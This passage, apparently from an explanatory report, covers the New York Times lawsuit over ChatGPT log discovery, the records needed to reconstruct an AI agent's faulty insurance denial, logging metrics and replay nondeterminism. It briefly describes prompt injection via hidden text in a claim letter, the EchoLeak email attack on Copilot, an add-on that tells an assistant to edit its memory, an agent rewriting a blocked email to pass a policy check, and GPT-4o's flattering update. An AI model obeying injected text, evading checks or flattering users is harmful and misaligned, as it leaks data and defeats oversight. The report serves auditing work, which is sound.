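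According to a later motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI keeps new conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. A search is therefore much easier in the first month than afterwards. The plaintiffs had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs before deleting or compressing them, and OpenAI said it could not.

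After learning that OpenAI was still deleting logs, the plaintiffs went back to Wang. On 13 May 2025 she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered even conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI (2025) filed a further opposition ten days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the plaintiffs' request inappropriate and a bad precedent. The court wound the order down that autumn. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, describes this as restoring users' control over their private chats.

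### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI held tens of billions of logs. It says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, in May 2025. The plaintiffs then asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that the computing and engineering costs rose with every record, because it had to retrieve each conversation from offline storage, decompress it and remove personal details. It offered 20 million instead, which it called "surely more than enough", according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs accepted that as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

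In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position, proposing to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI (2025) told Wang that it would find them partly by n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. This method finds verbatim copying well but can miss a close paraphrase. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported that OpenAI also argued that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant.

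Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that she considered full production appropriate. On 2 December she refused to reconsider. She pointed out that OpenAI had already spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million logs, which made little sense if it never meant to produce them. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic, and that neither possibility boded well for it.

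The irrelevant conversations are also needed to calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. Matching conversations alone would show only that it had done so. OpenAI itself later used all 20 million conversations to argue that such copying is extremely rare.

### What the judges decided about users' privacy

The people whose conversations were in the sample had no part in the lawsuit. Wang accepted that their privacy interests were sincere. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she held that de-identification and a protective order restricting who could use the logs addressed those interests, and that OpenAI had not shown why these safeguards would fail. In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

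OpenAI appealed to Stein. In its brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) argued that Wang had given too little weight to users' privacy and that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate. It also objected that Wang had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, which it said should not bind a different company's users.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls the government had intercepted, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of its business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case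 requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

That reasoning fits conversations users left in their history better than ones they deleted, which survived only because of a court order. Stein didn't have to decide whether it covered deleted conversations because, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample excluded deleted and temporary chats, as well as those of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. The exclusions protected some of the most sensitive conversations but made the sample less complete.

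### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. The company had added extra layers of redaction to the tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". At a hearing a month later, Wang called the number of redactions "mind boggling" and the data "unusable".

OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. The plaintiffs say that it still hid many of their own names and web domains. This matters because someone looking for copied Times articles would naturally search for the newspaper's name or web address. If the tool has masked both, the search misses the conversation even though the copied paragraph is still there, so a low count of matches may be partly due to the redaction.

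### Another 88 million

In late January 2026 the plaintiffs deposed Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf about its logs. Wang later found that objections during the deposition had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" a fair examination, and ordered a second deposition. But the plaintiffs had learned enough to ask for more data, including 78 million conversations from Project Giraffe, an internal project OpenAI had used to study regurgitation, a model's word-for-word reproduction of its training text.

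OpenAI resisted, arguing that the Project Giraffe data was incomplete and unrepresentative, and that it also came from the same pool of conversations as the 20 million. On 9 March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, which dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

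In May OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the 78 million conversations had been on a computer open to their inspection since April 2025. The plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had either failed to realise this or deliberately buried the data. The plaintiffs had been asking OpenAI for months what its various datasets were, so they couldn't easily have recognised the data themselves.

The older logs also could not fill every gap in the sample of 20 million conversations. ChatGPT sometimes adds web pages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The plaintiffs say that neither Project Giraffe set, one of 78 million conversations and the other of 10 million, contains any retrieval data. They depend mostly on the 20 million sample for the part of their case about retrieval.

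### The motion for sanctions

The plaintiffs had asked for sanctions over the logs by January 2026, when Lidgett (2026) reported on the dispute in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. Wang put off a decision in March. On 9 July the plaintiffs filed a much longer motion, based largely on Monaco's second deposition. The account below is theirs, and much of the testimony behind it is redacted in the public version of the motion.

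They allege that on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations, which made them unsearchable. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations that users had deleted or had set ChatGPT not to save, along with nearly all its API logs. An API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. The insurer in the nursing example would probably use one, so the API logs are the records most like those an investigator of automated decisions would want.

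The motion often mentions compression and deletion together, but they differ in whether the logs can be recovered. OpenAI drew the sample of 20 million logs from compressed storage, so compressed logs can be recovered with extra work. OpenAI says that deleted logs cannot be recovered.

The most direct allegation of disobedience concerns the May 2025 order. The plaintiffs say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be difficult and took no steps. Wang has not made that finding, but at a February 2026 hearing she referred to an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

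The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected for the sample. It substituted more than a million because the originals had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". In their motion, the plaintiffs count each group as 5% of the sample, but 731,402 is only 3.7% of 20 million, so the total is probably nearer 9%. They say the deletions happened while the preservation order was in force, but the court had wound that order down before OpenAI produced the sample in December.

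Even the logs that survived intact were hard to interpret. In March 2025 OpenAI told the plaintiffs that it had no documentation of what all the fields in its conversation logs meant, or of the classifiers that label conversations. Without such documentation, a reader can still understand the text of a chat, but may not be able to tell whether a code beside it means that ChatGPT searched the web, that a filter blocked something, or something else.

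Much of the motion is about whether OpenAI misled the court. In May 2025 Monaco declared under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. The plaintiffs say that by then OpenAI had built search tools for Project Giraffe and compiled tens of millions of de-identified conversations. They also say it had searched its API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after the newspaper sued.

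Both could be partly true. A tool that works on 78 million prepared conversations might not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. But the plaintiffs had proposed searching each month's logs while they were still in the 30-day tables, and OpenAI later searched those tables for an exercise Wang ordered. OpenAI would have a harder time explaining why it couldn't have searched them earlier.

The plaintiffs want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs for any purpose. They also ask her to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their articles, to tell the jury so, and to award them their costs. They rely on Rule 37(e), which covers lost electronic evidence, and Rule 37(b), which lets a court punish a party for disobeying its orders. They argue that even negligence can be enough for sanctions under Rule 37(b). A party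 worried about deletion therefore has a practical reason to seek an order early, before it has to prove what the other side intended.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the claims "blatantly false allegations" and said the Times kept trying to invade users' privacy as its case weakened (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

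OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in court in mid-August, accusing the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest and most complex discovery productions in American litigation. It also argued that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and sought sanctions for practices that are routine in hard-fought cases, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

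OpenAI gave more specific answers in its earlier filings. Its lawyers told the court that the Project Giraffe analysis addressed a different question from the plaintiffs', though they conceded that the two were closely related. They had also said that the particular Giraffe tool the plaintiffs identified did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for. OpenAI has argued throughout that people uninvolved in a lawsuit should be able to delete their own conversations. Keeping every deleted chat from December 2023 on, it argued, would have broken its promise to let hundreds of millions of people do so, in order to preserve a tiny number of relevant logs.

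An earlier dispute is a reason not to rely on either side's word alone. In November 2024 the plaintiffs reported that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data, and they repeat this in the motion. OpenAI says the plaintiffs asked for a settings change that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which they shouldn't have been using for storage. It says no data was lost and the plaintiffs only had to run their searches again. Both sides agree that something disappeared, but they disagree about who was at fault and how much it mattered.

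Wang responded to the motion in July by telling the parties to propose a briefing schedule, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling on it by late November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the parties were also still waiting for a summary judgment decision, which could resolve some or all of the copyright claims without a trial.

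### How deletions can bias a sample

While the motion was pending, OpenAI used the disputed sample in its defence. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts found rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. The lowest rate would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million, so at least one expert must have used a larger pool.

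If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, even 0.00012% of them would be 24,000. The count covers only verbatim copying, but the plaintiffs also complain about close summaries and retrieved articles.

Chance is one source of error in the estimate, and the only one a larger sample would have reduced. With 24 cases, the usual statistical margin is about ten either way, or 40%. The 120 million conversations the plaintiffs originally wanted would have yielded about 144 cases at the same rate, with a margin of roughly 17%.

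Deletion can bias estimates made from the surviving logs if users delete some kinds of conversation more often than others. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations reproduce a news article, a rate of 0.1%. If users delete 10% of all conversations at random, about 900 of the 1,000 survive among 900,000, and the rate is still 0.1%. But if users delete 10% of ordinary conversations and 60% of those that reproduce an article, perhaps because they were getting around a paywall, only 400 of the 1,000 survive among 899,500. The rate in the surviving logs is then about 0.044%, less than half the true rate.

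In general, if $r$ is the true rate, $s_c$ the share of copying conversations that survive and $s_o$ the share of other conversations that survive, the rate in the remaining logs is

$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{r\,s_c}{r\,s_c + (1-r)\,s_o} \approx r\,\frac{s_c}{s_o}$$

when $r$ is small. The size of the sample doesn't appear in the formula. Someone who drew 20,000 conversations from the survivors and someone who drew 500,000 would both be estimating 0.044%, and the second would just be more confident in the wrong answer.

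Nobody has shown publicly whether the real sample overstates or understates how often people used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles. Those who did may have preferred temporary chats, or they may never have thought about it. If they deleted these conversations less often than others, the surviving logs would overstate the rate.

Replacing about 1.7 million conversations probably affected OpenAI's headline figure less than excluding deleted and temporary chats did. For the replacements alone to have halved the count to 24, verbatim copying would have to be about twelve times as common in the missing conversations as in the rest. The replacements could distort the evidence on retrieval more than the headline figure. The plaintiffs contend that they left conversations with retrieved web pages underrepresented, and a processing error could have that effect if it tended to affect logs with a particular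 structure.

The plaintiffs want to keep using the sample even if Wang bars OpenAI from using it. They say they would use it only to show how ChatGPT works and what it does with their articles, without treating it as representative. A single genuine log can prove that copying happened even if the sample was badly drawn, so their position is less inconsistent than it may seem.

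## Which records are needed to reconstruct a failure?

To find out why an AI system contributed to a bad decision, an investigator usually needs a record of the steps between the prompt and the final output. This table lists the five possible faults in the home-nursing example and the record that would distinguish each from the others.

| What went wrong | Record that identifies it | What the record would show | Do the prompt and final output show it? |
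|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned last year's policy | The text the search returned | An edition with an 80-hour limit | No |
| A letter contained hostile text | The claim file as the model received it, and the text the search returned | An instruction to use 80 hours, although the search returned the current policy | Partly |
| The model misread the claims history | The calculator's inputs | 120 and 110, when the right inputs were 120 and 70 | No |
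| The calculator was faulty | The calculator's inputs and result | 120 and 70 went in, and 10 came out | No |
| The adjuster did not read the recommendation | The record of the review | Approval after four seconds, with no documents opened | No |

The prompt and final output can reveal only the hostile text in the letter, and only if the insurer stored the words its software extracted. An image of the page wouldn't show that text, because it is white type on a white background. Finding the text doesn't prove that it caused the denial, because the search might also have returned last year's policy. The investigator has to check the search result before blaming the letter.

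If the insurer could add one record, the full input to the third model call would be a good choice. An agent's input usually grows as it works, so by that call it contained the claim, the policy, the numbers sent to the calculator and the calculator's answer. That would be enough to tell the four technical faults apart. Saving a single late input works less well for long runs, because the software may cut or summarise earlier text to make room.

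### Logging every component

Ezell and colleagues propose an activity log covering every component of an agent, including its scaffolding. In the nursing system, the insurer would store the inputs and outputs of each component: the model, the code that assembles its input, any filter for hostile text, each tool, and any second model that checks the first one's work. Each entry needs a timestamp and identifiers for the session and component so an investigator can put the entries in order.

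They also match kinds of record to the kinds of cause they help to identify. User prompts and outside text help with contextual factors, and the scaffolding's logs help with system factors. In the activity log, only the written reasoning, the model's responses and actions, and the metadata are relevant to all three kinds of cause (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors). A company could leave private details out of its incident report, but it should keep the complete log for investigators who ask for it.

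### What the model received

The full input shows exactly what text the model received. If neither the insurer nor the provider still has a copy, the insurer can try to rebuild the input from the claim file, the policy and its own templates. But it would have to guess whether the software had cut any text to fit the model's input limit.

The user may not see some of the input. Many agents keep "memories", short notes about a user from earlier sessions, and add them to later inputs. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested the effect of such notes in 3,000 trials, in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using a fixed set of ten articles for each question. When the software inserted a sentence saying that the user liked to read a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources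 cited. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect.

Someone comparing the question with the answer would not have seen the sentence that changed the answer. Something similar could happen if a claims agent stored a note that a policyholder's earlier claims looked doubtful. The log should therefore include any memory that the software adds, and any change to that memory. Nian and colleagues found an add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, that instructed the assistant to modify its own memory file.

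TRACE, the research tool Hagar built for the experiment, stores both the context assembled before each model call and the request sent to the provider. Comparing the two can reveal faults in the code that converts the context into the request.

The system prompt's version shows which standing instructions applied. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A change to its system prompt caused this, and nobody could have found that change in the users' messages. The insurer probably keeps old versions of its system prompt with its source code, so it can recover the wording if the log gives a version number or an exact time. If the provider added its own instructions, only the provider may have them.

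The log needs to include either the retrieved text itself or a reference to a copy that won't change. If an insurer updates a policy every January but keeps the same document number, recording that number isn't enough, even with an archive of old editions, because it doesn't identify which edition was retrieved.

### What the system did

The final output is the easiest record to replace, because the recommendation probably survives in the claim file and the denial letter gives its substance. The outputs of earlier model calls are stored in fewer places but can be more informative. In the nursing run, the second call's output contains the numbers the model specified for the calculator.

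A tool call's arguments and result show what the system requested and what it received. If an insurer's system uses a calculator run by an outside firm, the firm's record of the request is useful even when the insurer's own log survives. Suppose the model's output contains a request for 120 minus 70, but the firm's record shows that the calculator received 80 and 70. Then the fault is in the software that passes requests from the model to the calculator, which the model's output and the calculator's result would not reveal.

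Ezell and colleagues also recommend that companies record errors, the tool's version, and the tool's state before and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but sometimes gives generic advice because it has exceeded the limit on lookups. If the log contains only successful calls, an investigator may see the poor advice but not why the agent gave it.

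Filter decisions show what the system's safeguards checked, blocked or let through. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the check.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, public information isn't enough to determine whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs,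 the written reasoning, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

The company that runs a filter usually has the only direct record of what the filter decided. If that record is lost, the company can sometimes recover the decisions by running the same version of the filter on the stored input. This is fairly reliable for a filter that applies fixed rules, but less so for one that is itself a language model.

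### Which model acted, with what access, and for whom

A log should contain both the model name that the software requested and the one that the provider reported back. They can differ because a general name may point to different versions over time. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for data about how software runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the two names, with "gpt-4" as an example for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the response.

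The exact model version matters because a model can change while keeping the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively flattering, as Ezell and colleagues recount. A log that records only "GPT-4o" wouldn't show whether an answer came before or after the update, although an accurate timestamp might. The insurer could ask the provider which version was running on 2 March, but would depend on the provider's records and willingness to help. The sampling settings belong in the same entry, mainly because anyone trying to replay the call will need them.

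Permissions show what the agent could do and who allowed it. In the nursing example, they could show why the search had access to last year's policy. Ezell and colleagues want companies to record whether the agent used the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it had created itself. An administrator may have changed the permissions since the run, so the insurer needs either a copy from that time or a history of changes.

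If one agent delegates work to another, the log should also connect the final action to whoever started the task. Nian and colleagues measure this with Attribution Completeness, the share of relevant actions for which the log records the whole chain of responsibility. If part of the chain is missing, an investigator may be able to reconstruct it by matching timestamps and request numbers across two companies' logs, provided both companies cooperate.

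Their paper also reports an experimental fallback called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned about 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, it achieved 22% to 24% attribution, compared with 0% to 4% for the other methods tested. The developer has to build in the signal beforehand, so this method can't help an insurer that made no preparations.

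### What the reviewer did

The record of human review should show what was on the adjuster's screen, which documents they opened, what they edited, how long they spent and what they decided. The insurer's claims software is probably the only source for most of this, and the model provider has none of it. The list of records proposed by Ezell and colleagues covers the agent in detail but has no entry for human review.

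The four seconds are strong but not conclusive evidence of a cursory review. The adjuster might have studied the claim that morning and returned only to press the button. A ten-minute review might include nine minutes on an unrelated phone call. The list of opened documents helps in both cases, and an edit to the recommendation is even better evidence that somebody read it.

Fault also depends on what the screen displayed. If it showed the policy limit, the hours used and the calculator's answer, a careful adjuster could have noticed that 120 minus 70 isn't 10. If it showed only "deny, exceeds remaining hours", even a careful adjuster would have had to look up the numbers, so much of the blame belongs to the insurer that designed the screen.

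If the review record is missing, sign-in times and the adjuster's other approvals that day may help. The adjuster can also testify, but is unlikely to remember one claim among hundreds. The insurer could recreate the screen, but it would need the old version of the software and the data displayed that day.

### Action Coverage Rate and Record Fidelity

A log may list every action and still contain too little about any of them. Nian and colleagues propose separate measures for coverage and detail. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of necessary fields that are preserved for the actions that do appear.

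Let $S_{\text{rel}}$ be the set of relevant actions, which the deployer has to define. For an action $s$, let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields that someone can recover from the log, and let $F_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct its outward effect. Then

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{\text{rel}} : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}$$

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s)|}$$

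where $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the set of relevant actions with at least one field in the log. If relevant actions took place and the log contains none of them, RF is 0.

Suppose the insurer counts six relevant actions in the nursing run and decides that each needs four fields. The insurer starts with a basic log and later adds the arguments and results of the tool calls.

| Actions | Fields needed | Fields in the basic log | Fields with tool contents added |
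|---|---|---|---|
| Three model calls | Input, output, model version, time | 2 of 4 each | 2 of 4 each |
| Two tool calls | Tool name, arguments, result, time | 2 of 4 each | 4 of 4 each |
| One approval | Reviewer, screen contents, time spent, decision | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Both logs contain five of the six actions, so ACR is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the basic log every covered action has half its fields, so RF is 0.5. With the tool contents added,

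$$\text{RF} = \frac{3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1}{5} = 0.7$$

An investigator can't identify any of the five causes from the basic log, even though it covers 83% of the actions. With the extra fields, the investigator can tell the four technical faults apart, but would identify the hostile text only by elimination and would still want to see the letter.

RF gives every field equal weight, which is a weakness. Losing the time of the calculator call would lower the score as much as losing its arguments, but only the arguments distinguish the misread history from the broken calculator. The score can also fall when the log improves. If the insurer added "approved" for the adjuster without the other three fields, ACR would rise to 1 but RF would drop from 0.7 to 0.625. It therefore makes sense to report both scores with a list of the missing fields.

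Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Suppose the insurer requires adjusters to open the claim file before approving a denial. If its software doesn't record which files they open, the result for every claim is "undecidable", which is different from finding a violation.

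This result covers only rules that a machine can check. A promise that a clinician will properly consider each claim is harder to check, because no single log field shows whether they did. The paper also doesn't specify what ACR or RF would be good enough for a particular use, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an investigation will succeed.

### What existing systems leave out

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier tools and proposals for testing, monitoring or auditing AI systems. None fully covered all five of the following: recoverable actions, the stages of a run, checkable rules, responsibility, and protection against alteration. The stages of a run were among the most neglected. Existing logs rarely identify retries, fallbacks, approvals or handovers, where an investigator would often look for an explanation.

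The comparison of existing tools is better evidence of missing records than the researchers' scan of six open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from a model, but these findings don't measure what the projects log. Static scans can also raise many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the same scanner on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 as likely false positives.

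The same paper describes Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run. It stores each tool's name, full arguments, output and time, along with the decision to allow, block or refer the call to a person. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds that a model call typically takes. Aegis captured only part of the delegation chain. The researchers built the tools used in all these experiments and tested only open-source systems, so the results are weak evidence of what a commercial insurer's software records.

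The basic log in the worked example is close to what software would produce under OpenTelemetry's recommended default settings. OpenTelemetry's conventions require the operation's name, the provider for a model call, and the requested model's name when it is available. They recommend recording the reported model, temperature, token counts and tool names. A separate page, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's identifier and version where they exist.

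The deployer has to switch on the optional fields that record system instructions, input messages, output messages, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry recommends against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. An insurer that never changed the defaults would know that its agent called a search tool and a calculator, but not whether the calculator received 80 or 120.

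Switching on these fields may not be enough. The conventions allow software to truncate long messages, which could remove the page with the hostile text. Under the conventions, an entry for a retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, so software can follow the format without storing any of the policy's text. For production systems with large or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the contents in separate storage and putting a reference in the log. This suits the nursing insurer well, provided it keeps the stored contents at least as long as the entries that refer to them.

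OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no dedicated fields for permissions, filter decisions, or a human reviewer's approval, edits and time. The insurer would have to add these. OpenTelemetry has since moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, so newer versions may differ.

The international guidance on agents drawn up in Singapore in 2026 recommends that developers keep more extensive logs, covering inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and written reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It also says the log should show how retrieved information influenced decisions. A log may not be able to do this, because it can show that last year's policy was in the model's input but not how much the policy affected the answer. To measure that effect, someone has to change the text and compare the results, as Hagar did with memories.

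The Singapore guidance describes what somebody should be able to reconstruct, and the OpenTelemetry conventions offer a format that different tools can read, so a company could reasonably use both. Following the format with its default settings would fall well short of the guidance.

### A minimum set and a fuller set

For an AI system that helps to make decisions about people, a reasonable minimum would be:

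- an identifier that connects every entry from the same run, with accurate times;
- the full input to the last model call before the decision, plus any earlier text that the software had cut or summarised by then;
- every model output, including requests for tools;
- the arguments and result, or the error, for each tool call;
- the requested and reported model, the sampling settings and the system prompt's version;
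- the reviewer's identity, the time the reviewer opened and decided the case, the decision and any edits.

References can replace repeated text if they point to exact copies that will last as long as the log. With this set of records, an auditor could tell all four technical faults in the nursing example apart and would have good evidence of the adjuster's lapse. The insurer could collect nearly all of the records from its own systems without help from the provider.

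A system that can deny medical care, move large sums of money or take actions that are hard to reverse needs a fuller set. As well as the minimum, its deployer should keep:

- the full input to every model call as sent, including memories and tool descriptions;
- what each filter checked and decided, with blocked attempts and retries;
- the permissions in force during the run and where they came from;
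- the chain of delegation from the person who started the task to the tool that acted;
- each tool's version and relevant state before and after the call;
- what the reviewer's screen showed and which documents the reviewer opened;
- a history of changes to the model, prompts, tools and scaffolding.

Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest storing logs for longer if an agent helps with financial decisions or has access to users' accounts. The deployer has to decide which set it needs before the system goes into use, because nobody will know at the time of a denial whether it will end up in court. The fuller set is the better choice for the nursing insurer, since a wrong denial can leave someone without care long before anyone investigates.

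## Can a decision be replayed from its log?

An investigator can usually rerun an AI system on the inputs in its log, but can seldom count on getting the original output, even if the log records every setting. The output depends partly on conditions that few logs include, such as how many other requests the provider's servers were handling at the time.

### How the settings affect the choice of token

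Under the softmax, the usual name for the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the odds between two tokens with scores $z_i$ and $z_k$ depend on the temperature $T$:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_k} = e^{(z_i - z_k)/T}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and a lower temperature magnifies it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that can look up an order (a score of 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The agent denies the request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1, 0.1% at 0.5 and 7.9% at 2.

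Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top until their total reaches $p$, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the three options other than denial have a combined probability of about 98% at a temperature of 1, so a top-p of 0.95 makes a denial impossible. At a temperature of 2, they total only about 92%, so denial remains possible. A log that includes the temperature but omits top-p may therefore not show whether the agent could have denied the request.

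The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. Each remaining token is assigned a part of that range equal in length to its probability, and the software picks the token whose part contains the number. An ordinary program generates these random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same numbers, provided the software uses them in the same order.

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. With no random draws, the same input should give the same output.

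### Why the same input can still give different outputs

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its answer. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums.

Providers process requests from different customers together in batches, and the usual code splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Another customer's request arriving at the same time as the nursing claim can therefore change the last digits of the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. This usually doesn't affect the answer, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

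*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that a Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but a claims agent could just as easily be choosing between two almost equally likely numbers.

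The lab then switched to batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This code is slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with the lab's improved batch-invariant version.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, on a shared machine, such a mode slowed a whole batch of eleven requests by 56% when only one of them needed a repeatable answer. It suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging, and it proposes a faster method.

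*CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that the calculations keep the same shape. On each of three models, 32 prompts produced the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities whether they ran alone or in a batch of 32. The answers were short, at most eight tokens, whereas the Feynman answers matched for 102. However, comparing probabilities is a stricter test than comparing tokens, because a rounding difference changes the probabilities before it changes a token.

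Like batching, prefix caching can also change a model's output. An agent resends its whole transcript at every step, so servers save their earlier calculations and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 tool-using tasks, sending one request at a time at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed. Every repeat matched exactly without caching, but with caching, a small Qwen model gave different output from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the researchers compressed its weights to about four bits each. The output depended on what the server had saved from earlier requests, which isn't part of the request itself.

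The differences had no detectable effect on the model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Even if overall accuracy stays the same, a changed decision on a single claim still matters to the policyholder.

An insurer that runs its own model could turn off caching and use batch-invariant code for a rerun. Every rerun would then give the same answer, but that answer might differ from the one given on 2 March, when the system ran without those precautions.

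### Seeds, fixed versions and retired models

Most deployers rent a model and have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the Chat Completions interface as non-deterministic by default and says the seed gives "some control". OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, said the seed would give "(mostly) consistent outputs". It also introduced the system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the systems behind a model. Where a provider returns such a code, it belongs in the log, because a different value in the rerun shows the investigator that the provider has altered its systems. Microsoft documents a seed for the OpenAI models on its Azure service.

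Customers report gaps in these controls. Users in *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that the seed worked only through Chat Completions, not through the newer interface that OpenAI's agent software runs on. Users in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that some GPT-5 models accepted only a temperature of 1.

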